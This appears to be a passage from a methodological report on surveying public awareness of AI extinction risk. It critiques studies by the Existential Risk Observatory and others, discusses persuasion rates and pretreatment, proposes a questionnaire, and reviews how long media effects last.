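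Other organisations test messages for different purposes. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people about AI, and ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that the research aimed to find the rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". A message can increase that support without making anyone more worried about AI. Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026), in *Persuasion with Precision*, used a randomised trial to test which arguments shift British attitudes to AI. They work for Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies, and in their subtitle they promise help with "winning the AI argument".

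The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* describes a test of quotations from prominent people with the names removed, which keeps voters from reacting to a speaker they dislike. But if Engagious is right that conservatives distrust warnings from company heads, a quotation from one could do well in such a test and badly in a real campaign.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objects to groups that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He cites a large British study as evidence that the extinction argument has largely failed, and expects a flood of messages about warfare and the environment instead. His objection applies to any test that measures only how alarming a message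 is, because a false or exaggerated claim can score as well as a true one.

Extinction was not the most effective theme in any of these tests. The evidence in its favour comes from experiments that compared an extinction message with no message or a neutral one, such as Hoes and Gilardi's, and from work with politicians. According to the LessWrong post, ControlAI used the extinction message to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. The message could work on politicians even if it fails on a poster, because a politician in a private meeting has time to ask questions and may have a professional reason to care about national risks.

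Seismic and ControlAI also want different things from the public. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and chatbots will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe, though they admit it might lead only to age limits. Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI expect people who don't know about extinction risk to settle for such half-measures. Whoever is right about policy, a message about jobs or children can't by itself raise awareness of extinction risk, because it doesn't tell people that some scientists think AI could kill everyone.

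## Does media add less when people have already heard of the risk?

A video about the risk of extinction from AI can't make people aware of that risk if they have already heard of it, but it may still change what they believe. Researchers therefore need to distinguish what people had heard before watching from what they already believed.

Dana, the bus driver, has heard that some scientists fear extinction but thinks it very unlikely. Suppose her nephew has never heard of those scientists, but grew up on *Terminator* films and puts the chance of extinction at 60%. He would learn something new from a documentary about the scientists' warnings, while Dana would learn little, even though her estimate has far more room to rise.

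Media items probably change people's minds less if they have already heard the arguments. However, the direct evidence on AI comes from a single evening at Harvard, and the better test is about climate change.

### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, interviewed him after the talk and raised counterarguments. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

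Two surveys asked attendees how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered the first survey, 113 the second and 89 both. Among those 89, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered theirs and 54 gave the same answer twice.

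The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, because of how the survey recorded answers. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median could only move from one midpoint to another. An increase from 59% to 61% counted as a rise of 20 points, and an increase from 41% to 59% counted as no change.

After the event, people also reported how much they had previously heard or read about the arguments.

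| Prior exposure | People | Moved up | Moved down | Change in mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The one remaining person had heard nothing and raised their estimate. Prior exposure, unlike earlier belief, predicted whose estimates moved. People with more exposure didn't start with noticeably higher or lower estimates, so already being near 100% doesn't seem to explain why the experts' estimates didn't rise.

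Random changes of mind are a poor explanation for the newcomers' results. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the risk changed their answer, and all nine moved up. If moves up and down had been equally likely, the chance of that would have been 1 in 512. The result for experts is much weaker because only two of them changed their answer. Both moved down, which would happen by chance one time in four. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as the idea that AI trained on human writing may understand human values better, but two people are too few to need an explanation.

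More seriously, the survey asked about prior exposure only after the event. Someone who changed their mind during the evening might conclude that they hadn't known much before it, and tick "a little". Less prior exposure would then be linked to larger changes of mind even if exposure had no effect on how people responded. Newcomers may also have differed from experts in other ways, such as age or trust in the speaker.

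The study has no control group, so demand effects could explain some of the rise. The audience had just spent an hour with Soares, and newcomers may have been readier to defer to him. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, and take this as a sign that their beliefs really changed. But someone who wanted to agree with Soares could easily have raised both answers.

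The Harvard audience was also unusual, with a starting figure ten times the median of 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although that question didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If many of them left because the talk hadn't convinced them, the results exaggerate its effect. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, so he had an interest in the outcome.

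*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) provides stronger evidence on prior exposure. It randomly assigned 10,527 people either to learn that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate or to read something else. Beforehand, participants guessed on average that the figure was 85%. The message corrected guesses more among people who had been less familiar with it and among those whose first guess had been lower. The researchers infer that repeating the message might bring diminishing returns.

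Earlier belief mattered here, perhaps because the question has a correct answer and someone who already guesses 97% can't get any closer to it. Nobody knows the correct probability of extinction, so a good argument could raise or lower an estimate of 80%. The climate sample was not representative either, since the researchers recruited through social media and about two-thirds of participants had degrees.

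### How much room was left?

The climate experiment also shows that comparisons between groups can mislead when the groups start from different guesses. The message corrected right-leaning people's guesses slightly more than left-leaning people's, largely because right-leaning people started further from 97%. If a left-leaning person and a right-leaning person had both guessed 75%, the left-leaning person would probably have changed their guess more.

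Studies of awareness need a similar allowance. If 7% of people name AI as a possible cause of extinction before watching a video, 93% are left to convert. A simple way to take this into account is to divide the rise by the share who were left:

conversion rate = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Suppose a video raises the share of people who name AI from 7% to 47%, converting 0.40 / 0.93, or 43%, of those who hadn't named it. Suppose a newer, equally effective video then reaches an audience in which 34% already name AI. It converts 43% of the other 66%, which adds only 28 points. A campaigner who compared the raw gains of 40 and 28 points would wrongly conclude that the newer video was worse, or that the public had become harder to persuade.

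The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that awareness among Americans rose from about 7% in December 2022 to 34% in 2026, so raw gains from different years aren't comparable. The problem is smaller over a few months. Between the Observatory's two rounds of media tests, in December 2022 and April 2023, the baseline rose from 6.9% to 12.3%. A gain of 40 percentage points would have required 43% of unaware participants to become aware in the first round and 46% in the second. From a baseline of 34%, it would require 61%.

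Barten's "conversion rates" don't adjust for the baseline because he divides by all participants, including those who had already named AI.

A funder may still care more about the raw gain. At the higher baseline, 100 views produce 28 newly aware people instead of 40, so if every view costs the same, each newly aware person costs about 40% more.

The conversion rate is unreliable when almost everyone already agreed beforehand. At Harvard, agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. In a group of 89, that is a rise from 83 people to 85, a net gain of two from the six who had not agreed. The conversion rate is therefore 33%, but it would have been half that with one fewer person agreeing afterward. The share who *strongly* agreed is a steadier measure because more people could still move up to that answer. That share rose from 73% to 85%,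 a net gain of about 11 from the 24 people who had not strongly agreed.

The rate can also fall as awareness spreads, even if the message stays the same. Suppose an article has an 80% chance of convincing each of 50 people and a 10% chance of convincing each of another 50. On average, it convinces 45 of the 100. Of the 55 who remain, 45 are from the harder-to-convince group, so if all 55 read it again with the same chances as before, it convinces only 12 or 13 of them (about 23%). Americans who still didn't name AI in 2026, after years of news coverage, may include many people who are similarly hard to convince.

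In a randomised experiment, researchers can use the control group's result in place of "before". In *Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) call the resulting figure the persuasion rate and use it to compare studies of advertising, voting and other behaviour. In an experiment from the 1920s, for example, 42% of people who received a card reminding them to register to vote did so, compared with 33% of a control group. The card persuaded 0.09 / 0.67, or 13.4%, of those who would not have registered without it.

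In the invented video experiment from the first section, 35% of viewers and 15% of the control group named AI afterwards. By the same calculation, the video converted 0.20 / 0.85, or 24%, of the people who would not otherwise have named it. Using the viewers' own before-and-after figures, 10% and 35%, would have given 28%.

### What if the control group has already read the news?

Members of a control group may have heard a video's message before the experiment. Political scientists call this pretreatment, and it can make an effective message look useless.

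Suppose a message leads half the people who see it to name AI, nobody names AI without seeing it, and seeing it again has no effect. The measured effect is then smaller when more people have already seen the message in the news.

| Had already met the message | Control group naming AI | Viewers naming AI | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 60% | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
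| 90% | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

The message works equally well in every row. But in the last row, an experiment with 300 people in each group would have a margin of error of about 8 points and could easily fail to detect the effect.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow's full formula corrects for this:

*f* = (*y*₁ − *y*₂) / (*e*₁ − *e*₂) × 1 / (1 − *y*₀)

Here *f* is the persuasion rate, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the shares of viewers and of the control group who name AI. The terms *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the shares of the same two groups who have come across the message anywhere, and *y*₀ is the share who would name AI if nobody had come across it. In the middle row, the formula gives (0.50 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.60) × 1 / (1 − 0), or 50%, which is the true rate.

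To use it, researchers must know how many people in the control group have already come across the message. They must also assume that those people are no easier or harder to persuade than everyone else. That is doubtful, because people who read about AI have often chosen to.

Slothuus (2015), in *Assessing the Influence of Political Parties on Public Opinion*, warns that experimenters are most likely to find no effect when the influence outside the experiment is strongest. He uses a definition of pretreatment by James Druckman and Thomas Leeper, who studied the problem in 2012. Under this definition, people must have noticed a similar message before the experiment, been influenced by it, and still been under its influence when the experiment began. The radio item therefore pretreated Dana for a study of awareness, because she learned of the claim and remembers it, but not for a study of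 agreement if it left her estimate of the risk unchanged.

Slothuus tested the idea in a Danish telephone survey in 2006. People gave their opinion of a proposal to spend more on cutting carbon dioxide emissions, which the interviewer attributed at random to the Social Democrats, the left-wing Red-Green Alliance, the Conservatives or "some people". Voters already knew the first two parties as green, and naming either of them made little difference. The Conservatives' support was more surprising, and naming them raised centre-right voters' support for the proposal by 15% of the scale's length.

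Slothuus concludes that the green parties had probably influenced their voters long before the survey. His results fit that explanation but don't prove it. Centre-right voters may have responded to the Conservatives because they trust parties on their own side, whether or not the news surprised them. Centre-left voters already averaged 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, so their scores had little room to rise, and the experiment can't show whether their parties had caused those high scores.

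The same uncertainty affects Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on extinction headlines, which began about eight months after the 2023 statement on extinction risk made world news. Many members of the control group had probably seen similar headlines by then, but the main text of the article doesn't report how many. The rise of 0.28 points on a five-point scale is therefore the effect of five additional headlines. The effect of first exposure would also be 0.28 points if earlier news had changed nobody's mind, but 0.56 points if earlier news had already had its full effect on half the participants.

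Campaigners can also use prior exposure to excuse any disappointing result, by saying that the message had already worked. Researchers could check this by asking people what they have heard about the risk, then randomly assigning them to a video or a control group. The question could itself introduce people to the claim, so researchers should ideally ask it weeks earlier, among questions about other news. Prior exposure would be a good explanation if the video had a large effect on newcomers and almost none on people who knew the claim, and if those people already named AI about as often as the newcomers did after watching.

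Another check is to repeat the same experiment every year with new participants. If people are already learning from the news what the video would tell them, the control group's figure should rise towards the viewers' figure, as it does in the table above. If the video is becoming less persuasive, the viewers' figure should fall towards the control group's. The measured effect would shrink in both cases, so researchers need to publish both groups' figures as well as the difference between them.

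## Does becoming aware of the risk mean agreeing that it is real?

Dana, the bus driver, knows about the scientists' claim but doubts it, while her nephew believes in the danger but hasn't heard that any scientist does. Two more invented relatives cover the other two combinations of awareness and belief.

| | Thinks the risk is real | Thinks it is negligible |
|---|---|---|
| **Has heard the scientists' claim** | Dana's sister, who has read a book about it and puts the chance at 40% | Dana, who heard about it on the radio and puts the chance at 1% |
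| **Has not heard it** | Dana's nephew, who has seen the *Terminator* films and puts the chance at 60% | Dana's father, who has never thought about it and would put the chance at zero |

Only Dana and her sister are aware in the strict sense. Most survey questions sort the family differently.

| Question | Sister | Dana | Nephew | Father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name three likely causes of extinction | AI | No AI | "Robots" | No AI |
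| How likely is extinction from AI? | 40% | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| Are you concerned about it? | Yes | Somewhat | Yes | No |
| Should preventing it be a global priority? | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Have you heard that some scientists fear it? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A researcher who used the open question would misclassify two of the four people, counting Dana as unaware and her nephew as aware. The father agrees that preventing extinction should be a priority because it sounds sensible, although he first heard the idea in the question itself.

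A commenter on one of the Existential Risk Observatory's posts pointed out that people like Dana may know of the claim but consider other causes of extinction more likely. The Observatory agreed but doubted that this mattered much, because very few people have three other serious worries about extinction. But the question asks for three events, and nearly everyone in Rethink Priorities' British survey named three, so people may list events that don't seriously worry them. Dana named asteroids only because she needed a third answer.

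The confusion also affects studies of media items. Suppose researchers show four videos to four groups of 100 people and ask them three questions before and after.

| What the video mainly does | Have heard the claim | Think the risk is real | Name AI among three causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs people, who find it convincing | 50 → 70 | 30 → 50 | 10 → 30 |
| Persuades people who already knew the claim | 90 → 90 | 30 → 50 | 10 → 30 |
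| Reminds people who already believed it | 90 → 90 | 50 → 50 | 10 → 30 |
| Informs people, who reject it | 50 → 90 | 30 → 30 | 10 → 10 |

One video made 40 people aware of the claim, twice as many as any other video. Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that this video failed and that the other three worked equally well.

### People who know the arguments and reject them

Some people remain unconvinced after studying the arguments for weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with strong records of predicting events. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic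 spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament, where four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side.

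The researchers chose participants for the later project for their strong disagreement, so an ordinary viewer may be easier to persuade. Still, ignorance of the arguments can't explain the gap between 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk. Wider awareness can therefore make a well-informed person *less* pessimistic, because a society aware of a danger may act on it.

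Members of the public give simpler reasons. Rethink Priorities asked Americans who disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction to explain why. In 23.4% of the answers, people rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. In 8.8% they said that AI would remain under human control, and in 5% they said that it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough to do harm. They had all read the statement, so they knew of the idea they were rejecting, but they may not have known the arguments for it. People who think AI must be sentient to be dangerous probably don't know those arguments.

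The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement, that other problems matter more, is compatible with believing the risk is real. A person who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction might still want governments to deal with climate change first. A researcher who counted everyone who disagreed as a sceptic would misclassify that person.

### What happens when people hear both sides

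On 22 June 2023 an audience in Toronto voted before and after a debate on whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Agreement fell from 67% to 64%, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the sceptics as the winners.

If the votes are accurate, the audience's agreement with the claim fell even though their awareness of it must have risen or stayed the same.

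The fall is weak evidence. Karl von Wendt, in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, explains that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and it is unknown how many people replied. The share first announced was 61%. If a random 500 people had replied, the margin of error would have been about 4 points, which is larger than the fall. People who answered the email may also differ from those who didn't.

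Agreement could also have fallen without the sceptics being any more persuasive, because the larger side loses more people when the same share of each side switches. If one in ten people on each side had changed their minds, 6.7% of the audience would have stopped agreeing and 3.3% would have started. Agreement would then have dropped from 67% to 63.6%, almost exactly the recorded result.

That example also shows why Munk Debates (2023) was wrong to announce that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. Three points was the *net* change. In the example, 10% of the audience switched sides, but most of the switches cancelled out. Before the debate, 92% of the real audience had said they were willing to change their minds. To find out how many did, the organisers would have had to match each person's two votes.

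Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased, had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He suspects that newcomers found their arguments hard to follow, whereas almost everyone already knew the sceptics' rule of thumb that people have always feared new technology. He may be right, but a vote on a whole debate can't show which arguments changed people's minds.

The research group AI Impacts tested the effect of counterarguments more directly in a survey of about 570 people. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, people who read arguments for AI risk alongside counterarguments lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by 1.3% on average. The audience at Harvard became more worried even though Greg Kestin raised objections, but Kestin was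 interviewing Nate Soares, not trying to beat him. A study of a one-sided campaign video may therefore overstate how much viewers would agree after hearing a capable opponent.

Debates can also attract people in the nephew's position. In *Some thoughts from a university AI debate*, an organiser of a student debate at University College London recalls that about two-thirds of the audience raised their hands when a participant asked who thought AI was an existential risk. The organiser guessed that fewer than a quarter had engaged with AI safety, such as by reading books or articles on it. If both figures are right, at least four in ten of the audience agreed without having engaged with the subject. They may have picked up the claim from the news or from the debate itself.

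### Does awareness lead people to support regulation?

Campaigners want the public to be aware of the risk mainly because they expect awareness to lead to regulation. In a 2026 post, the Existential Risk Observatory writes that higher awareness seems to make national or global regulation considerably more likely.

The evidence comes from the seven media tests of April 2023. Participants said whether AI laboratories should pause the training of AI systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months, and whether the US government should impose a pause if the laboratories did not act quickly. The table uses averages from the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*.

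| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories should pause: yes | 24% | 39% |
| Maybe | 37% | 34% |
| No | 39% | 27% |
| Government should impose a pause: yes | 22% | 35% |
| Maybe | 34% | 34% |
| No | 44% | 31% |

(The post gives the number of participants as 300, but its companion post, the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, gives the correct figure of 350.)

The Observatory combines "yes" and "maybe" answers when it reports that the share of people in favour of a laboratory pause, or open to one, rose from 61% to 73%. This makes a pause look like a majority position from the start. Well under half of respondents said "yes", even after the media items.

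The studies had no control group, so demand effects may account for some of the rise. A more specific problem is that several items argued for a pause. After viewing, support for a laboratory pause was highest, at 54%, among people who saw either CNN's interview about why AI experiments "must be paused" or CNBC's about why AI "needs a six-month pause". These viewers may have accepted an expert's recommendation without becoming more convinced that AI could cause extinction. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants a version with the recommendation cut out.

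Participants also rated how likely they would be to vote in a referendum on a pause, from 0 to 10. The average rose by 1.5 points after the CNN interview and after Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time, but by only 0.1 and 0.3 after the two Fox News items. The Observatory reasonably takes the increase as a sign of interest in the outcome, but the rating doesn't measure support, because someone determined to vote against a pause could also answer 10.

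The Observatory says that people it counts as aware often support a government pause, as do some of those it counts as unaware, but "some" seems too modest. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by a group that campaigns for a pause, reports that the Observatory found 15% of Americans aware and 66% in favour of a government pause. Even if every aware person was in favour, 51 of the 85 unaware people in every 100, or 60%, were too. The 66% may include people who answered "maybe", since the list's earlier figure, 56%, matches the April 2023 share with "maybe" answers included.

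Over the same period, the share counted as aware rose only from 12% to 15%, which could be due to chance. Support rose by 10 points, which is less likely to be due to chance. If these figures are comparable, most of the new support must have come from something other than more people naming AI.

Other polls from April 2023 show the same mismatch. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause, and 69% supported it. That month, 12% of the Observatory's participants named AI. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It did not offer "maybe" as an answer or mention extinction.

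People also don't have to be very worried to want regulation. In a poll of 2,444 American adults on 14 April, Rethink Priorities found that 51% supported a pause and 70% supported regulation, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Even if the other 28% all supported regulation, another 42% of adults must have supported it without worrying much.

This needn't be inconsistent. People who rarely think about plane crashes still want aircraft inspected. One sceptic in the forecasting project wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying, because both were far too high. An argument that raised that person's estimate from 1% to 25% would have greatly changed their belief without changing the policy response they favoured.

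*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), however, analyses a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 Americans and finds that people who saw more risk in AI were much more likely to support restrictions. Someone one standard deviation higher in perceived risk tended to be 0.59 standard deviations higher in support for banning advanced AI, after adjusting for age, politics, trust and other differences. Perceived risk predicted support better than anything else in the analysis.

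But the measure of perceived risk averaged four answers, only one of them about extinction. The others were about harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations, so someone worried about fraud or unemployment could score highly. Agreement that AI was likely to cause extinction averaged 3.86 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the midpoint. Support for banning AI smarter than humans averaged 4.66, so some people evidently wanted a ban without thinking extinction likely. People also answered all the questions in one survey, and a general dislike of AI could have raised their scores on both risk and regulation.

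The evidence does not show that hearing about AI leads people to want it restricted. In the same survey, people who used AI or came across news and stories about it more often saw slightly less risk (correlation −0.11). Because that measure combines use with news, it can't show the effect of news alone. Trippenbach and colleagues find little strong evidence that prominent warnings of extinction have made the public more interested in regulation.

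*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) concludes that awareness depends on how much information people encounter, whereas support for regulation depends on trust, perceived risk and whether people think existing European rules go far enough. Someone who knows every argument about extinction may therefore see no need for a new law because they trust the regulator, while someone who knows none of the arguments may want one because they distrust technology companies.

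People who disagree about the size of the danger can also want the same policies. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compares the views of 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters on 18 possible harms. According to the summary in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), voters thought the harms were more likely and more serious than experts did, but both groups favoured regulation. A June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that a majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either a ban or no rules. In focus groups run by Engagious, the argument for such measures that worked with both liberals and conservatives started with present problems, including jobs and harm to children.

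The Observatory reasonably replies that rules differ, and it thinks a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction, rather than job losses, is still unlikely. Someone worried only about unemployment would have less reason to accept the drawbacks of halting the most powerful systems. Awareness could therefore matter a great deal for policies with serious drawbacks, even if it hardly matters for popular ones. None of these polls tests that idea, but researchers could do so by naming a drawback of each policy, such as a five-year delay in new medicines under a pause, and checking whether support holds up better among people who know and accept the extinction argument.

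### Is raising awareness a neutral aim?

The Observatory's early studies counted it as a success when people raised their estimate of the chance of extinction, and as no effect when they lowered it. Trying to raise that estimate is persuasion, which is different from informing people that some scientists fear extinction.

Suppose Dana's nephew watches a documentary in which Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20% and LeCun says it is far lower. The nephew then lowers his own estimate from 60% to 15%. He has learned that scientists take the danger seriously, roughly how large some of them think it is, and that others disagree. Under the Observatory's rule, the documentary would count as having had no effect on him.

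When Barten presented the first of these studies online, a reader objected to measuring success by how many more people had "a new nightmare to stress them out". Barten replied that people can handle such emotions and have a right to know. He said that learning of the risk at a talk a few years earlier had caused him stress at times, but it had led him to work he found meaningful and he had never regretted it. He also knew nobody who wished they had not been told about climate change in the 1990s.

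His own experience is a poor guide to everyone else's, because few people who watch a frightening video will go on to found an organisation. The right to know is a better argument, and a good reason not to keep the warnings from the public. But it applies equally to the objections, including LeCun's reasons for not sharing Hinton's fear of extinction. It also doesn't justify preferring a higher estimate to a lower one, since nobody knows the correct figure. Campaigners who think the danger is great can argue for that openly, but a researcher should then record the result as persuasion.

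### A questionnaire that separates the parts

A researcher could avoid most of these problems by asking about each part in turn, starting with the question that gives the least away.

| What it measures | Possible question | Dana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Name three things that could cause human extinction. | Nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid |
| Recall of the claim | Which of these have you heard scientists warn could cause extinction? | AI, pandemics |
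| Understanding | Why do some scientists fear this from AI, and why do others disagree? | "It might stop obeying us. I don't know what the others say." |
| Belief | How likely is AI to cause extinction this century? You may answer "no idea". | 1% |
| Confidence | How sure are you of that answer? | Not very |
| Importance | Which of these problems should the government work on first? | The cost of living |

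The list for the recall question should include a warning that no scientist has made, because some people say they have heard of anything. If 70% claim to have heard the warning about AI and 12% claim to have heard the invented one, the researcher can estimate the true share by assuming that 12% of those who hadn't heard about AI said yes anyway:

(0.70 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.66

So about 66% had actually heard it. The estimate would be too high if people were more likely to pretend they had heard something about AI, which is in the news, than about an obscure topic.

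The question about understanding would distinguish Dana from her sister, who could explain both sides. The people marking the answers must not know which video or article each participant saw. The forecasting project used a similar test, in which its sceptical and worried participants summarised each other's arguments.

Belief and confidence need separate questions because someone who has studied the subject for years and would be surprised to change her mind can say 5%, and so can someone who is guessing. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the difference with a die. You know that one side has a star and two do not, but you know nothing about the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is reasonable, because you are sure of only one star. If they ask whether a star *could* come up, 4/6 is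 reasonable, because four sides might have one. Someone who answers a question about AI with a single percentage might mean either.

Researchers should also distinguish worry from belief. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which short stories about an identifiable victim raised concern more than statistical ones did, apparently because they were more vivid. A moving story can make readers more worried without convincing them that the harm is more likely.

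To test a media item with this questionnaire, researchers could randomly assign 2,000 people to four equal groups. One group would read an article arguing that AI could cause extinction, and another would read an article of similar length and quality arguing that it won't. A third group would read both, in random order, and the control group would read about something unrelated. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be at most about 6 percentage points.

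Both articles would tell readers that some scientists fear extinction, so recall should rise in all three groups that read about AI. Belief should rise among people who read only the warning and perhaps fall among those who read only the rebuttal. The group that read both would show how much of the warning's effect remains when people also read the rebuttal. If many more readers of the rebuttal than people in the control group named AI in response to the open question, while their estimates of the risk stayed the same or fell, they would be naming it because they had just read about it. Researchers could then no longer treat a rise on that question as a sign of agreement.

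## How long do the effects last?

Nobody knows whether the effects last even a week, because no published study of a media item about AI extinction risk appears to have surveyed the same people again days or weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys and the Harvard survey measured only immediate change. Hou and colleagues had people read a packet of warnings and asked all their questions in a single session, which lasted 38 minutes on average.

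In studies of other subjects, the duration of media effects varies widely. About half the effect of a newspaper opinion piece can remain after a month, but a television ad can lose nearly all of its effect within a week.

### Where the "about half" claim comes from

Barten tells funders that about half of the effect of the Observatory's articles lasts. This claim predates the group's surveys. In *Existential Risk Observatory results and 2022 targets*, the group wrote that, according to research, 15–20% of readers change their opinion after reading an op-ed (an opinion article by an outside writer), and that about half of these changes last. It later applied the same fraction to its own tests of articles and videos, but acknowledged that it had not investigated how long the effects lasted.

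The research is very probably Coppock, Ekins and Kirby's *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), which has similar figures. The researchers randomly assigned 3,571 people on Mechanical Turk to read one of five real op-eds or nothing. Each op-ed took two to four minutes to read and argued for a libertarian position, such as a flat tax or private health care for veterans. On average, the op-eds moved opinions on their subjects by 0.52 standard deviations, according to *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which corrects some of the article's figures.

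Coppock and colleagues asked the same questions 10 and 30 days later without showing the op-eds again. About half of the effect remained after 10 days, and it hardly shrank after that. They had expected a steadier decline. They suggest that an op-ed both reminds readers of certain considerations and gives them new information, and that only the effect of the reminder fades.

This is good evidence about op-eds, but it only partly supports the Observatory's claim. The study measured agreement with policies, whereas Barten's figures come from the open question. It also provides no evidence about what happens after 30 days. Coppock and colleagues consider their estimates a possible upper bound, because people outside a survey can skip an article that bores them.

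The Observatory also treats an average effect as a count of the people affected. An average effect can halve because half the readers return to their old opinion, or because every reader moves halfway back. In the second case, the share who still name AI depends on whether the weakened belief is strong enough for readers to name AI as one of three dangers.

Finally, Coppock and colleagues compared readers with a control group, but the Observatory had none, so halving its 40% to 20% would probably overstate the lasting effect. The media items probably led only about a quarter of participants to name AI, and half of that is 12% or 13%.

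### Advertising and news

In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers randomly choose when its television ads began in 18 media markets and how many ran each week. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes daily telephone interviews with about 1,000 registered voters. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the ads ran. A week later, the effect was −0.17 points, or practically zero.

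The main ad showed sweeping landscapes and ended with Perry saying he was proud of Texas. Voters could learn little from it about Perry, who was already their governor, so Gerber and colleagues reasonably conclude that it worked mostly as a reminder.

*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimated how fast the effects of campaign ads fade. It compared the preferences of roughly 12,000 people in the 2000 presidential election with the ads that had run in each person's area over the previous six weeks. Half of the ads' effect disappeared in about four days, and some 5–10% remained after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, half disappeared in only one or two days, and the researchers found no effect that lasted beyond about five.

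These half-lives are rough because the researchers did not control where the ads ran and had to adjust for news and local campaigning. The estimates also depend on the shape of the curve fitted to the data. For the presidential ads, one curve gives a half-life of 2 days and another gives 11 days.

The effects of news can fade quickly too. Researchers who study framing, a journalist's choice of which side of a story to stress, have sometimes checked how long its effects last. Hill and colleagues say they usually decay rapidly, and cite a 2004 study by Claes de Vreese as an example. They also describe an experiment by Dennis Chong and James Druckman in which strong arguments about urban growth changed people's opinions, but most of the change was gone 21 days later. It lasted only among the few who scored highest on a test of how much they like to think things through. Reports of American deaths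 in Iraq affected support for the war for longer, with the effect halving in about 30 days.

### Conversations with chatbots

Since 2025 several large studies of AI persuasion have included follow-ups. They tested conversations instead of articles, but they provide the best recent figures.

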